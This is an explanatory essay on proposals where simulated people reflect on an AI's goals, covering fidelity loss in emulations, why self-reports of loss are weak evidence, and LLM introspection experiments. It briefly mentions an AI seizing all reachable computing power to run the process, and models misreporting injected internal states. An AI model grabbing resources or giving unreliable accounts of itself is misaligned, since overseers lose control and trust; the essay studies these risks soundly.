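# Fidelity loss in simulated human reflection, and how to check for it from outside

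## Proposals in which simulated people reflect on our behalf

Anyone who builds a very capable AI system must give it a goal. People disagree about which goals are worth pursuing, and most expect to change their minds about some of them. In one family of proposals, the builders therefore describe a process of reflection, and the AI takes as its goal whatever that process would conclude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as the values a rational agent would hold in ideal conditions.

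In some of these proposals, a simulation of a living person (the original) does the reflecting, because no living person can spend five centuries thinking about ethics. The simulation is a simulated reflector, or reflector, if its designers intend its deliberation to count as the original's own. Determining whether it does count is the hard part. If a flaw in the simulation produced the conclusion, the original has no particular reason to accept it, however long and careful the thinking was.

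### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, guessing that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. In a sense, Fred wanted box B all along, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition. More generally, a person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be.

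In the box example, the extrapolation needs only one fact. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks him what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and new skills, and he would have to settle moral questions that he cannot yet pose. Yudkowsky grants that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of those later Freds. He grades the gap by what he calls distance. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained the answer. At medium distance, he would need long teaching before it looked obvious in hindsight. At long distance, he cannot comprehend it. Someone checking an extrapolation can therefore ask Fred at short distance, but at long distance we would expect him to be baffled whether the extrapolation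 had gone well or badly.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI estimate what someone, such as a much-educated Fred, would think by modeling each person's mind in as much detail as the estimate requires. The AI would use the model to approximate what the real person would think after a set of upgrades: gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, and growing up for another fifty years. It would also have to estimate how people would influence one another. Then it would look for wishes on which the extrapolated people strongly agree, hence the word "coherent". That combining step has its own problems, and its result also depends on the quality of the individual models.

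### A goal that a hypothetical person defines

Yudkowsky left the extrapolation itself as "something complicated". Eight years later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to define it in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claimed that, to his knowledge, his proposal was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not think he had adequately solved the problem of controlling an AI.

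In rough outline, the construction starts with brain-imaging data from one person and defines a model of that person as whatever a brute-force search would find to explain the data. It then places the modelled person in a hypothetical environment with a computer of unlimited power, where they can deliberate for as long as they like, with whatever help they can build. The process finally outputs a value, U, and the AI's goal is to maximize U.

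The goal is defined even if nobody runs the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a personal blog essay critical of the scheme, compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which is definite but hard to compute exactly. The AI would reason about U without having it, as a mathematician can with that number. In the LessWrong thread under Christiano's announcement, *formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader argued that an AI can follow the instruction while it is still weak, since it only needs to reason about what the hypothetical process would probably output. Another replied that in practice the AI might have to run the process, and might consume everything within reach to get the computing power.

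Christiano's account in the thread differs a little from the 2023 essay, which describes the person inside writing down a set of values for the AI to adopt. In his account, the process outputs a single number, and the AI tries to control that number. It may be able to do so because the people inside may simulate the AI, watch how it reasons about them, and set the number accordingly. They could, for instance, reward it for replacing itself with some other kind of agent. The reflectors could therefore steer the AI's conduct in detail rather than only issue one verdict on ethics, and any defect in their thinking would affect all of that conduct.

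Christiano proposed delegating the philosophy to simulated people because a catastrophe might be near, and he thought it better to work on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. Another LessWrong post from 2012, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, rejected this approach. It reduced the plan to two hypothetical functions, one that makes a causal model of a researcher and one that asks the model to solve the problem, and objected that all the difficulty had been moved into functions nobody knows how to write. The post argued for studying how humans actually decide, working out the essentials of that process, and idealizing it by its own standards. A commenter replied that researchers had a workable approach only to the delegated version.

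Even someone who sides with the commenter should take from the objection that delegation lets the builders skip developing a theory of good reflection. Anyone who later wants to check whether the simulated people are reflecting properly will need the theory they skipped.

### Emulation, prediction and the digital twin

An emulation simulates the causal workings of a particular person's brain in enough detail to behave as that person would. Christiano's hypothetical person is an emulation. No one has emulated a human brain. According to the 2012 objection, nonhuman AI would most likely arrive before anyone had the hardware and neuroscience to do so, and that is what has happened so far.

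Abstract prediction estimates what someone would conclude without simulating the thoughts that would lead there, as people do all the time for their friends. Yudkowsky leaned towards this approach, partly because a sufficiently detailed simulation might itself be a person. He pointed out that he could imagine people, at least approximately, without creating new ones in his head. But he worried that a ban on sentient simulations might limit the accuracy of predictions about individuals and might also "create systematic biases". Today this kind of prediction exists only in its everyday form, and nobody can do it for fifty years of someone's moral growth.

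The two can occur together. In Christiano's construction, an emulation defines the goal, but the AI cannot run the emulation and must predict its answer. The emulation may differ from the person it copies, and the AI's prediction may differ from what the emulation would have said, so a check that rules out one error does not rule out the other.

The third kind of stand-in is the digital twin, a language model that receives detailed information about one person and answers as that person. Digital twins already exist, so researchers can compare their answers with the originals'. A comment under the 2012 objection described something a little like them. The commenter suggested giving an AI a long string of data that one person produced and asking for the most probable program that would have generated it. That program should function much like an emulation, without anyone having to examine the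 person's brain. The commenter also noted that it would be hard to separate the person from the rest of the world that shaped the data. Digital twins have a similar problem, because the language model fills gaps in the information about one person with what it learned from millions of others. A twin may also reach the original's answer by reasoning the original would never use. This hardly matters in a survey, but it may matter a great deal in a long deliberation, where each thought depends on the one before.

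The proposals rely on emulation or very long-range prediction, but digital twins are the stand-in that people can test. Results from twins therefore apply to the proposals only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some faults than for others.

### Idealization and fidelity loss

A reflector is useful only if it differs from its original in some way. Idealization is an intended change to the reflector, such as added knowledge or time. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, lists three main directions of change for an individual: more true knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater self-knowledge with some increase in self-control. Fidelity loss is an unintended difference between reflector and original that can change the conclusion.

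Idealization and fidelity loss can look identical from outside. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. An extrapolation that turns down Fred's hatred is idealization, because it follows a wish that Fred really has. If the modelling process had instead failed to capture hatred, the simulated Fred would also spare Steve and might give the same reasons. But the change would not have been based on Fred's wishes, and the same failure might also have removed his anger at injustice, which he never wished to lose. For a similar reason, Yudkowsky refused to let programmers extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred on their own authority, because the judgement that compassion is better is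 itself a human judgement, and he wanted it to come out of the extrapolation.

One of the three forms of fidelity loss is omission, in which the simulation lacks a faculty or motive of the original. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, so a modeller might reasonably leave hunger out. Yet the capacity to go hungry, and to suffer generally, seems to be part of the basis of empathy. A simulated person who had never been able to want food might reach odd conclusions about famine. The author objects more broadly that every simplifying assumption in the brain model becomes an ethical assumption that nobody deliberately chose.

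Drift is fidelity loss that accumulates over the steps of a deliberation and is not explained by the reasons considered. One participant in the LessWrong thread asked readers to picture being shut in a box for life to answer a single moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. An exact copy of the prisoner's brain would go the same way, so accuracy at the start does not prevent drift. Christiano replied that his hypothetical person has unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making a very pleasant place to work and a community to share it. Others objected that building a world from nothing might itself change a person's character, and that the temptation to put off the question for ever would be strong. One commenter thought that keeping both oneself and a society of emulations from drifting was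 far too hard for one person.

An emulation with altered cognition has all of the original's faculties, but they work differently. Suppose the living Fred stays troubled for days after hearing of a stranger's misfortune, while his emulation feels the same pang but loses it within a minute. Someone who listed the emulation's emotions would find none missing, but its decisions about strangers could still differ greatly from Fred's.

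Some changes are hard to classify as either drift or legitimate idealization. Christiano admitted that a person with infinitely powerful computers would soon realize that their situation was hypothetical, and that in their place his own views on the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. This change has a reason, so it is not drift, and idealization is supposed to add true knowledge. But this knowledge is true of the simulated person and not of the original. Whether such a change should count against the simulation depends on what the simulation had to preserve, which its designers must decide before they test anything.

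For all three forms, it matters a great deal whether the error is systematic, meaning that it leans the same way each time. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI might predict a whole population more reliably than any one member of it. In his example, the AI might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. If the models' errors are independent, averaging over n people shrinks the random part of the error in proportion to 1/√n, so it almost vanishes across billions of people. But averaging does not reduce an error that every model shares, so if the modelling method leaves hunger out of everyone, the estimate can be very precise and still wrong.

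Yudkowsky's main safeguard inside the process can miss a shared omission. He wanted the AI to stop guessing if it found the extrapolation too chaotic, and then to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. The trigger is unpredictability (which he calls spread) together with self-contradiction in what people want. A shared omission need not produce either, and it might even make the models agree more.

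### What the first round can fix in place

Yudkowsky called his scheme an initial dynamic, a first procedure for working out what procedure people would want instead. He did not intend it as a permanent government. The successor might be another AI, a legislature, a constitution, or something nobody has thought of. He found this reassuring because the programmers would not have to get everything right the first time, as long as their first procedure was good enough to lead to a better one.

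Simulated reflectors could plausibly correct many of their own faults this way. A person who knows they are tired can put off a decision until morning, and a reflector with good judgement but a patchy memory could ask for a better memory in the next round. This works only if reflectors can still notice what they have lost. Reflectors who can't feel hunger may see no need for the next generation to feel it. The second round would then lack hunger by deliberate choice, but the first round's approval of that choice would count for little, because the same omission shaped it.

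Yudkowsky saw that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different stable endpoints, each best by its own criterion. This didn't much worry him, as long as the result was a good place to live. That attitude seems fair when the choice is between competent designs, but it is harder to extend to fidelity loss. Damaged reflectors can also reach a stable endpoint they fully approve of, so checking for stability doesn't distinguish them from faithful ones. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could refuse it, but he thought this safeguard far from trivial to set up.

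How much a loss of fidelity matters depends on whether reflection tends to converge. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the possible conclusions to a hilly landscape, where the right answer may be so visible that a traveller on any lesser hill will see it and move on. A modest loss at the start would then only delay arrival. The author accepts that this may be true but would not stake the future on it. If the reflectors stop on a lesser hill, they give the AI a goal that only resembles the right one, and an AI that pursues that goal with all its power can produce an outcome very different from what the right goal would have produced.

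## Deciding what the simulation must preserve

Testing a simulated person for losses requires first deciding which differences count as losses. No simulation will match a brain in every respect, and most of the mismatches probably don't matter. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) tried to say which ones do. He imagined operators telling an AI to scan a human brain and run it as a program, because they want some very valuable information sooner than the living person could produce it.

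### Adequate and faithful simulations

Call the physical process D and the simulation S_D. Yudkowsky counts S_D as adequate if using it in place of D, for whatever purpose the operators had in mind, yields nearly the same expected value. If V is the value of what follows from using a process, and ε is some small amount, the condition is

|E[V(D)] − E[V(S_D)]| ≤ ε

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The simulation can therefore be adequate even if it sometimes reaches a different verdict from the brain, as long as these differences lose almost no value on average.

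Yudkowsky points out that the definition is value-laden, because applying it requires a view about what is valuable. The same emulation may be adequate for one job and useless for another. An engineer's upload that had lost all affection for other people might still design a sound bridge, but nobody should let it choose an AI's goals. In Yudkowsky's own example, the AI makes a tiny systematic error in how it models serotonin, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, and the error turns the upload into a psychopath. This error is serious only because of what people would lose by relying on a psychopath's conclusions.

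This is a problem for anyone who wants simulated people to reflect on ethics. The designers delegated the reflection because they did not know what V was, but they need to know V to check the simulated people. They can recognize that an emulation is a psychopath without a theory of value. But if it reaches a slightly different view of, say, what the living owe to future generations, they cannot use the definition to tell whether anything of value has been lost.

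Yudkowsky hoped that a second standard, faithfulness, would avoid some of this difficulty. He compared it to asking an AI to have a low impact on the world, which may be simpler to specify than avoiding only bad impacts, because the latter requires an account of everything bad. A faithful simulation would stay close to the original whether or not anyone cared about a particular departure. The standard would exclude the serotonin error along with many changes that nobody would mind, so it is stricter than adequacy, but it may be easier to state. It would still have to let the programmers work at some level above individual quarks, and the simulation would have to run fast enough to be worth having. Yudkowsky did not fully define faithfulness.

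### Why the simulation cannot match exactly

Faithfulness can't require a simulation to produce the same output as the brain. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in starting state grows until two histories no longer resemble each other in detail. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is almost certainly chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap for the field, think this is very plausible, since even a system of three neurons can become chaotic. They first consider a strict definition of simulation, which requires the model's outputs to stay within a fixed tolerance of the original's whenever the two start in nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. Chaotic systems don't meet this definition because the outputs eventually diverge.

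Yet living brains are full of random noise, and people remain recognizably themselves in spite of it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The simulation would then follow a course practically indistinguishable from one that the original might have followed. (Errors below the noise can still add up if they all lean the same way, as they would if every synapse released slightly too much serotonin.)

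Under the softer standard, a tester compares the reflector's conclusion with the range of conclusions that the original could have reached. That range may be narrow for an afternoon of reflection, but nobody knows how wide it is for five centuries of moral philosophy. If it is wide, a damaged reflector could land inside it by luck, and a faithful one would report only one of many conclusions that the person might have reached.

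### Choosing which functions count

Someone has to pick which relations between input and output the simulation must preserve, since chaos guarantees that some will change. Aiming to preserve "the brain's function" doesn't settle the choice because, as Yudkowsky argues, a brain performs any number of functions. For instance, it can be treated as a device for computing whether the total number of synapse activations is odd or even. Nobody would care if an emulation got this wrong, even though it would have failed to preserve something the brain really does.

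Engineers make the same choice when they emulate a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulator usually reproduces the stored bits and the operations on them, but not the electronics, because we are interested in the bits. But to reproduce an analogue video effect, the programmer may have to simulate the circuits in detail. They call which properties are relevant "a crucial issue" for brains, and propose graded success criteria. To count as an emulation of an individual, a model must resemble the original brain's activity more than it resembles any other brain's, and it must keep most of the person's memories and skills. That standard may suit neuroscience, but it seems too weak for a reflector. Yudkowsky's psychopath might meet it by remembering the original's childhood, playing the piano as the original did, and being more like the original than like anyone else.

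Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, ask for more. They assume that emulation will eventually work, and define fidelity as how closely the emulation corresponds to the real person. They propose measuring it with a large battery of tests, ranging from the timing of nerve impulses to memory, language and social understanding. The emulation's scores should match the person's, not exceed them, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too.

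They admit that no standard battery of tests exists and that passing even a comprehensive one would not be sufficient. They also expect people and organizations to make different trade-offs. One of their hard cases is the brain's limited supply of oxygenated blood. Ordinary behavioural tests may not detect any effect from leaving that limit out, and some people might be glad to be rid of it. Carboncopies, the foundation where both authors work, also acknowledges that the criteria for a successful emulation depend heavily on assumptions in the philosophy of mind.

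Before the scan, the original person has to choose which functions the simulation must preserve, with advice from the designers about what is feasible. The simulated person presumably knows themselves better than any engineer does, but a psychopathic upload would have little reason to include compassion.

### When an improvement is also damage

The original may find it hard to decide what the simulation must preserve. Suppose Ruth is a lawyer who represents tenants facing eviction, and she has a bad temper. At home she shouts at her sons and regrets it, and for years she has said she wishes she were calmer. At work the same temper keeps her on cases her colleagues would drop. Her emulation gets angry as easily as she does but calms down in half the time.

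The emulation stops minding an eviction by lunchtime. That is an improvement if Ruth's wishes are what she says about the person she would like to be, but damage if they are what she gives her working life to. The measurement is the same in both cases. Philosophers disagree about whether anger belongs in moral judgement at all, but the emulation's designers have this problem even if it does.

The designers might look for a method of idealizing people that is correct for everyone, such as asking what Ruth would want if she were calm and had full information. There are good reasons to doubt that any one such method is the right one. With full information, Ruth would know how often her anger had made her unfair and how often it had kept her going, but not how much unfairness to accept for the sake of persistence. The designers could also just as well consult her right after a hearing, when she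 is angry, so if they consult her only when she is calm, they have already half decided against anger.

They could instead follow Ruth's own opinion about how to idealize her. She may not have a settled opinion, and her answer may depend on whether she last lost her temper with a landlord or with a child. Even if she always gave the same answer, her anger and her wish to be less angry are both her attitudes, and it isn't obvious why the wish should take priority. She could also be mistaken about the method, since people sometimes approve of a way of reflecting until they discover that it would lead them to give up something they love.

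Asking an idealized Ruth doesn't help much, because someone must first decide how to idealize her, and she will probably approve of whatever method they chose. If they make her calm, she will be glad of it, even though a furious Ruth would think she had given up.

Yudkowsky recognized this circle in his 2004 paper, noting that you can't ask what definition of the made-up word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. He proposed proceeding in steps. The AI first works out what Ruth would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then lets that wiser Ruth define the next step, and tracks how far the simulated Ruth has moved from the living one. Following this method, the designers would give her the facts about her temper while leaving the temper alone, and only then ask whether to change it. That is surely better than changing her knowledge and her temper at once.

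Ruth's approval of a change is meaningful only if she understands what the change will do and has not yet undergone it. If she has, her approval may be one of its effects. For large changes, there may be no one who meets both conditions. No human being could absorb everything that an advanced AI knows, so the designers would have to enlarge Ruth's mind before they could explain the choice to her. Her ways of reasoning and perceiving are bound up with her personality, so enlarging them might alter the preferences the designers wanted to consult. An AI might also lead her to either answer using only true information, by choosing which facts she sees and in what order.

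Ruth may come close to giving informed consent to a change as modest as recovering from anger more quickly, because she remembers both calm years and angry years, but nobody comes close to giving informed consent to fifty years of moral growth at many times human speed.

Still, not every standard is arbitrary. All sensible methods of reflection might eventually lead to the same conclusion about Ruth's temper. Even if they don't, they will lead to the same conclusion on some points. For example, no plausible version of Ruth, calm or furious, wants to lose her compassion because of an error in simulating serotonin. Designers can treat such points as fixed. Where sensible methods continue to lead to different conclusions, there may be no fact for a test to discover, and Ruth will have to decide which of her possible selves she is willing to defer to.

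### Leaving out sentience for ethical reasons

Designers may also accept some loss of fidelity to protect the simulated people. A sufficiently detailed model of Ruth might be conscious. Yudkowsky observed in 2016 that an AI that checked its method by watching millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each might create and then kill millions of people. One way to avoid this is to permit only non-sentient models, which have no experiences.

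Yudkowsky feared in 2004 that such a rule could make the extrapolation inaccurate and biased. He also thought it might prevent the extrapolation from starting, or stop the AI from working out what people would decide about particular moral questions, such as what makes a simulation sentient. He had no solution and told readers to ask him again in a year.

He did not explain how the bias would arise, but one route is easy to imagine. Ruth thinks pain matters partly because she has felt it. A model without feelings would have to reach her opinions about pain some other way, perhaps from patterns in what she has said before. This might work well for toothache but badly for a question she has never considered, such as whether a computer program can suffer. To obey the rule, the AI would also need a working test for sentience before it built any models. If that test were wrong, the AI could leave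 out the parts of people that would have let them correct the test.

The designers would intend the ban but not its effect on anyone's moral conclusions, and that effect is a fidelity loss. They may be right to accept the loss, but they should record it in the specification so that whoever receives the verdict knows to put less weight on what it implies about suffering and digital minds.

### A specification for Ruth

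Suppose Ruth, who is also dyslexic, agrees to the scan. Her designers should copy her first, compare the copy with her, and only then make the changes she wants, one at a time. If they copied and improved her in a single step, a tester who found a calmer Ruth could not tell whether the improvement or a fault in the copy had made her calmer. Linssen and Koene recommend testing early for a related reason. Leaving a biological body behind may itself shift a person's desires and goals, and the longer a tester waits, the harder it is to separate that shift from the effects of the new hardware.

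In the specification below, "match" means that the copy differs from Ruth no more than she varies from one week to the next.

| Feature | Requirement | What would count as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for strangers | Must match | A stranger's trouble affects her decisions less, or for less time |
| Anger at wrongs done to other people | Must match | She drops a case that the living Ruth would pursue |
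| Memories behind her moral views | Must match | She keeps the opinion but has lost the experience that led her to it |
| Dyslexia | Must match in the first comparison; help with reading comes later, at her request | She reads faster before anyone has given her help |
| Wording, and which examples come to mind | May vary | The variation always favours one conclusion |
| Verdicts on which the living Ruth wavers | May vary | She comes down on the same side every time |
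| Blood supply and other bodily upkeep | May vary | Leaving it out alters any feature that must match |
| Factual knowledge and time to think | Designers will increase both | The AI shows her only the facts that support one side |
| Outbursts at her sons | Designers will reduce them, once she has heard the likely effects and agreed | Her anger on behalf of tenants fades as well |

Ruth wrote the two entries on anger herself. They may turn out to be incompatible, because a single mechanism in her brain could drive both kinds of anger. She has asked the designers to leave her temper as it is if the entries do conflict.

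## What simulated people can report about their own losses

If Ruth's copy goes through her specification and reports that nothing is missing, that should reassure the designers very little, even if they are certain it isn't lying. Asking the copy is the easiest way to check it, because it has her memories, knows which features she wanted to keep, and can examine its own feelings for as long as the designers like. This is an inside check, which is a test that a reflector runs on itself or a report it gives about itself.

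### How a loss goes unnoticed

To notice a loss, a mind must be able to examine its present state and compare it with a standard. When Ruth has a cold and can't taste her coffee, she notices because the cold hasn't affected her memory of how coffee tastes or her ability to judge the difference. A fault in an emulation may damage the simulated person's memory and judgement as well, so that they can't notice what they have lost.

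When one of a copy's faculties changes, the standard it uses to check that faculty may change too. Suppose Ruth's anger about an eviction would have lasted for days, but her copy's fades by lunchtime. To check itself, the copy recalls an eviction from before the scan and asks whether today's case upsets it as much. But it has to recreate the old anger with the emotional capacities it has now, so that anger fades quickly too. The two cases feel about equally bad, and the copy finds no difference.

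The comparison itself may also be damaged. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) illustrates this by comparing artificial agents with and without a component that models the agent itself, using 20 random starting points. Accuracy on the task was almost the same, at 88.5% with the component and 88.2% without it. Given one correct answer and one wrong one, an agent with the component was more confident in the correct answer 92% of the time. Without the component this figure was 50%, which is chance, because the agent was almost equally confident in everything it did. A reflector with a similar fault could go on reasoning well and be equally confident in its compassion whether or not it had any left.

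Or the copy may notice the difference and approve of it. Ruth has said for years that she wishes she were calmer, so her copy can explain any new calm as self-improvement before anyone looks for a technical cause. Neurologists call it anosodiaphoria when patients acknowledge a deficit but show no concern about it. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) applies the term to language models that recognized contradictions in a piece of work when questioned, but had still delivered a clean-looking report. If the designers ask Ruth's copy only whether anything is wrong, it will answer "no" whether it has noticed nothing or likes what it has noticed.

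### Checking a faculty with itself

The philosopher William Alston called an argument epistemically circular if a person has to rely on a source of belief to argue that the same source is reliable. His main example was sense perception. People can check their eyes against their hands, or against what others tell them, but they need their senses to do either.

Bootstrapping is a form of this circularity that looks like a real test. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, a driver who has never checked her fuel gauge sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then reasons that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full, so the gauge was right that time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, because she would have recorded the same perfect score for a broken gauge. Ruth's copy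 could test its compassion in the same way, by considering a hundred hard cases, feeling some concern about each, judging that amount of concern to be fitting, and reporting a hundred successes.

A defender of simulated reflection might answer that living people have the same problem. Ruth cannot show that her own moral judgement is reliable without using it, and nobody concludes that she should stop using it. Alston held that a circular argument for a source's reliability can support its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable, though he saw that a believer in crystal balls could offer an argument of the same form.

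This is a good answer to someone who demands proof that the copy's moral judgement is sound. But the designers are asking only whether the copy's judgement matches Ruth's, and they can look for evidence outside the copy. They also have a particular reason for doubt, because the copy, unlike Ruth, has just come out of an untried process of scanning and simulation. Yudkowsky needed his first procedure to be good enough to lead to a better one, because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". If the reflectors are part of that procedure, their own reports cannot establish that it works.

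### What the assurance is worth

The weakness of the copy's assurance can be put in numbers. Say the designers think there is a 30% chance that the copy has lost something important. A faithful copy would say "nothing is missing" 99% of the time, since it might occasionally worry over nothing, and a damaged copy would say it 95% of the time. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has an emulation to measure. Bayes' rule, which tells a person how far to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

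P(loss | "nothing is missing") = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.29

The suspicion falls from 30% to about 29%. Asking again hardly helps. Ten independent assurances would bring it down to 22%, but ten answers from one copy are not independent, because the fault that produced the first answer also affects the other nine. (Agreement among several copies made by the same method has a similar weakness.)

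A complaint would be much more informative. On the same figures, a damaged copy says that something is missing 5% of the time and a faithful one 1% of the time, so a complaint raises the probability that the copy is damaged from 30% to 68%. The designers should therefore take complaints seriously, even though they can learn little from a copy that reports no loss.

The assurance would bring the suspicion down to 5% only if a damaged copy gave it just 12% or so of the time, which means noticing its losses almost nine times in ten. That might be realistic for some losses. A copy that had lost Ruth's ability to recognize faces would soon find out, because everyone would look unfamiliar. A copy's assurance could therefore be good evidence that it still recognizes faces but nearly worthless as evidence that it still cares about strangers, so the designers would need a separate estimate for each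 line of the specification.

### Losing function and losing consciousness

So far, "loss" has meant a change in what the copy feels, thinks or does that could affect its conclusions. But the copy might do everything Ruth would do and yet have no experiences. Philosophers have argued about that possibility for decades, usually by imagining a brain that is gradually replaced.

Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, a blog essay on simulated people, describes a thought experiment in which engineers replace one of the author's neurons with an electronic device that responds to signals as the neuron did. They then replace the rest one by one, and his behaviour never changes. If he noticed his thoughts becoming less vivid, he might say so, but that would be a change in behaviour, which the set-up rules out. The author concludes that he would notice nothing, and he believes that a sufficiently accurate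 simulation of a person would be conscious.

The philosopher David Chalmers has a fuller version, the fading-qualia argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). If experience disappeared during the replacement, it would either vanish all at once with one particular neuron, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually. If it faded, the person would at some point have only faint experiences but sincerely insist that they were vivid, while being otherwise perfectly rational. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such a person could be so wrong about their own mind, and concludes that experience would most probably survive. A critic can reply that certain brain injuries leave people that wrong about themselves, but unlike the person in the thought experiment, those people no longer function normally.

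Whoever is right, an exact functional duplicate of Ruth would say the same things about its experiences whether or not it had any. Its testimony is equally probable in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it gives no evidence either way, and neither does any other test of its behaviour. This matters a great deal for what the designers owe the copy, but less for whether they can use its verdict, since an exact duplicate would reach a verdict that Ruth herself could have reached.

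A functional loss makes the copy behave differently from Ruth in at least some circumstances. For instance, it might drop a case that she would have pursued. An observer can in principle notice this even if the copy never does. The replacement argument doesn't rule out such a loss, because it assumes that every device reproduces its neuron's signals exactly. The designers of a real emulation would be trying to find out whether this is true.

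### People who notice and people who do not

Brain damage and medication already alter people's faculties, and the people affected differ greatly in how much of the change they can report. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some patients with a paralysed left arm insist that they can move it. This failure to recognize a deficit caused by brain damage is called anosognosia. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the brain's visual areas leaves people blind, but they claim to see and may describe a room confidently and wrongly. They appear to be sincere, and bumping into furniture doesn't necessarily convince them that they are blind.

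Other people notice a loss and complain about it. Some patients on antidepressants find their emotions have gone flat, and they can't cry at a funeral or enjoy good news. People with depersonalization feel detached from themselves, and many describe a numbness that distresses them. Evidently, someone can lose much of their feeling and still be bothered by the loss.

People who lose the same faculty can differ in whether they notice. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but don't know it, whereas people who lose both eyes in an accident do. The likeliest explanation is that the damage extends further in Anton's syndrome, though neurologists still argue about the details. An eye injury spares the parts of the brain that register whether sight is working, but in Anton's syndrome the damage may reach those parts or cut them off from the visual areas. Patients with blunted emotions can usually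 remember having felt more, and they retain enough concern to be bothered by the difference. When medication causes the blunting, they also know when they started taking it and can sometimes stop, which gives them two recent states to compare.

Doctors mostly hear about emotional blunting from patients who complain of it, so the cases patients notice are easier to count. If someone's feelings fade without their noticing, a doctor might never hear about it unless a spouse mentions it. Frontal brain damage, which can change a person's feelings while leaving much of their reasoning intact, may be a closer parallel than blunting to an emotion missing from an emulation.

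Simulated people might therefore notice a loss, depending on what the fault has spared. Ruth's copy might have lost the capacity for lasting anger and still remember, as a plain fact, that she once lay awake for three nights over a family in Leeds. If it sleeps soundly after a similar case, it may begin to wonder whether it has changed. Ruth's diary would be a better guide than the copy's memory, because the scanning process cannot have altered it. Comparing itself with the diary would be an outside check, because the copy did not write the diary.

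*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) cites rehabilitation studies of a similar method, in which people with anosognosia became more aware of their deficits after watching recordings of themselves. But watching recordings does not help everyone, and Ruth's copy would have to read the diary with whatever faculties it had left. It might decide that Ruth had been exaggerating or unwell. The diary also covers only what she thought worth writing down, and few people record that they still care about strangers.

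### What language models report about changes to themselves

Nobody can yet damage an emulation and ask it how it feels, but researchers can do something like this with a language model by altering its internal state, knowing exactly what they altered, and then questioning it. *Signs of introspection in large language models* (Anthropic, 2025) announced the best-known experiment of this kind, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes it in full.

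As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and patterns in these numbers can represent concepts. To find the pattern for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a request to talk about a particular word, then subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on some trials. On those trials, he added the pattern to the activations while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, stayed coherent, and reported the injected thought before mentioning the word. The last condition was needed because a model that had already mentioned the word might have inferred the answer from its own output.

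Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the pattern was injected at the best strength and in the best layer of the network. Neither it nor the other production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey concludes that the models have some, but highly unreliable, awareness of their internal states. In one failed trial, he injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

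The models did much worse when they did not know what to look for. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but the model appeared to recognize the injected concept in only 2 of 50 answers. A reflector with an unexpected fault would be in much the same position, because its designers could not tell it which fault to look for.

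In another experiment, Lindsey interfered with what a model uses to judge its own past actions. He inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently checked the word against a trace of its earlier intentions, and because he had changed that trace to match the reply, the check no longer detected the insertion.

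*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. In the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, respectively. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time in any layer, and three out of four of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. Injections also led Qwen to make strange claims about itself. In 29% of trials at one setting where it detected injections well, it claimed to feel as though it had hands. A reflector with this ability might correctly report that something is wrong but invent the explanation, and designers who trusted that explanation would fix the wrong thing.

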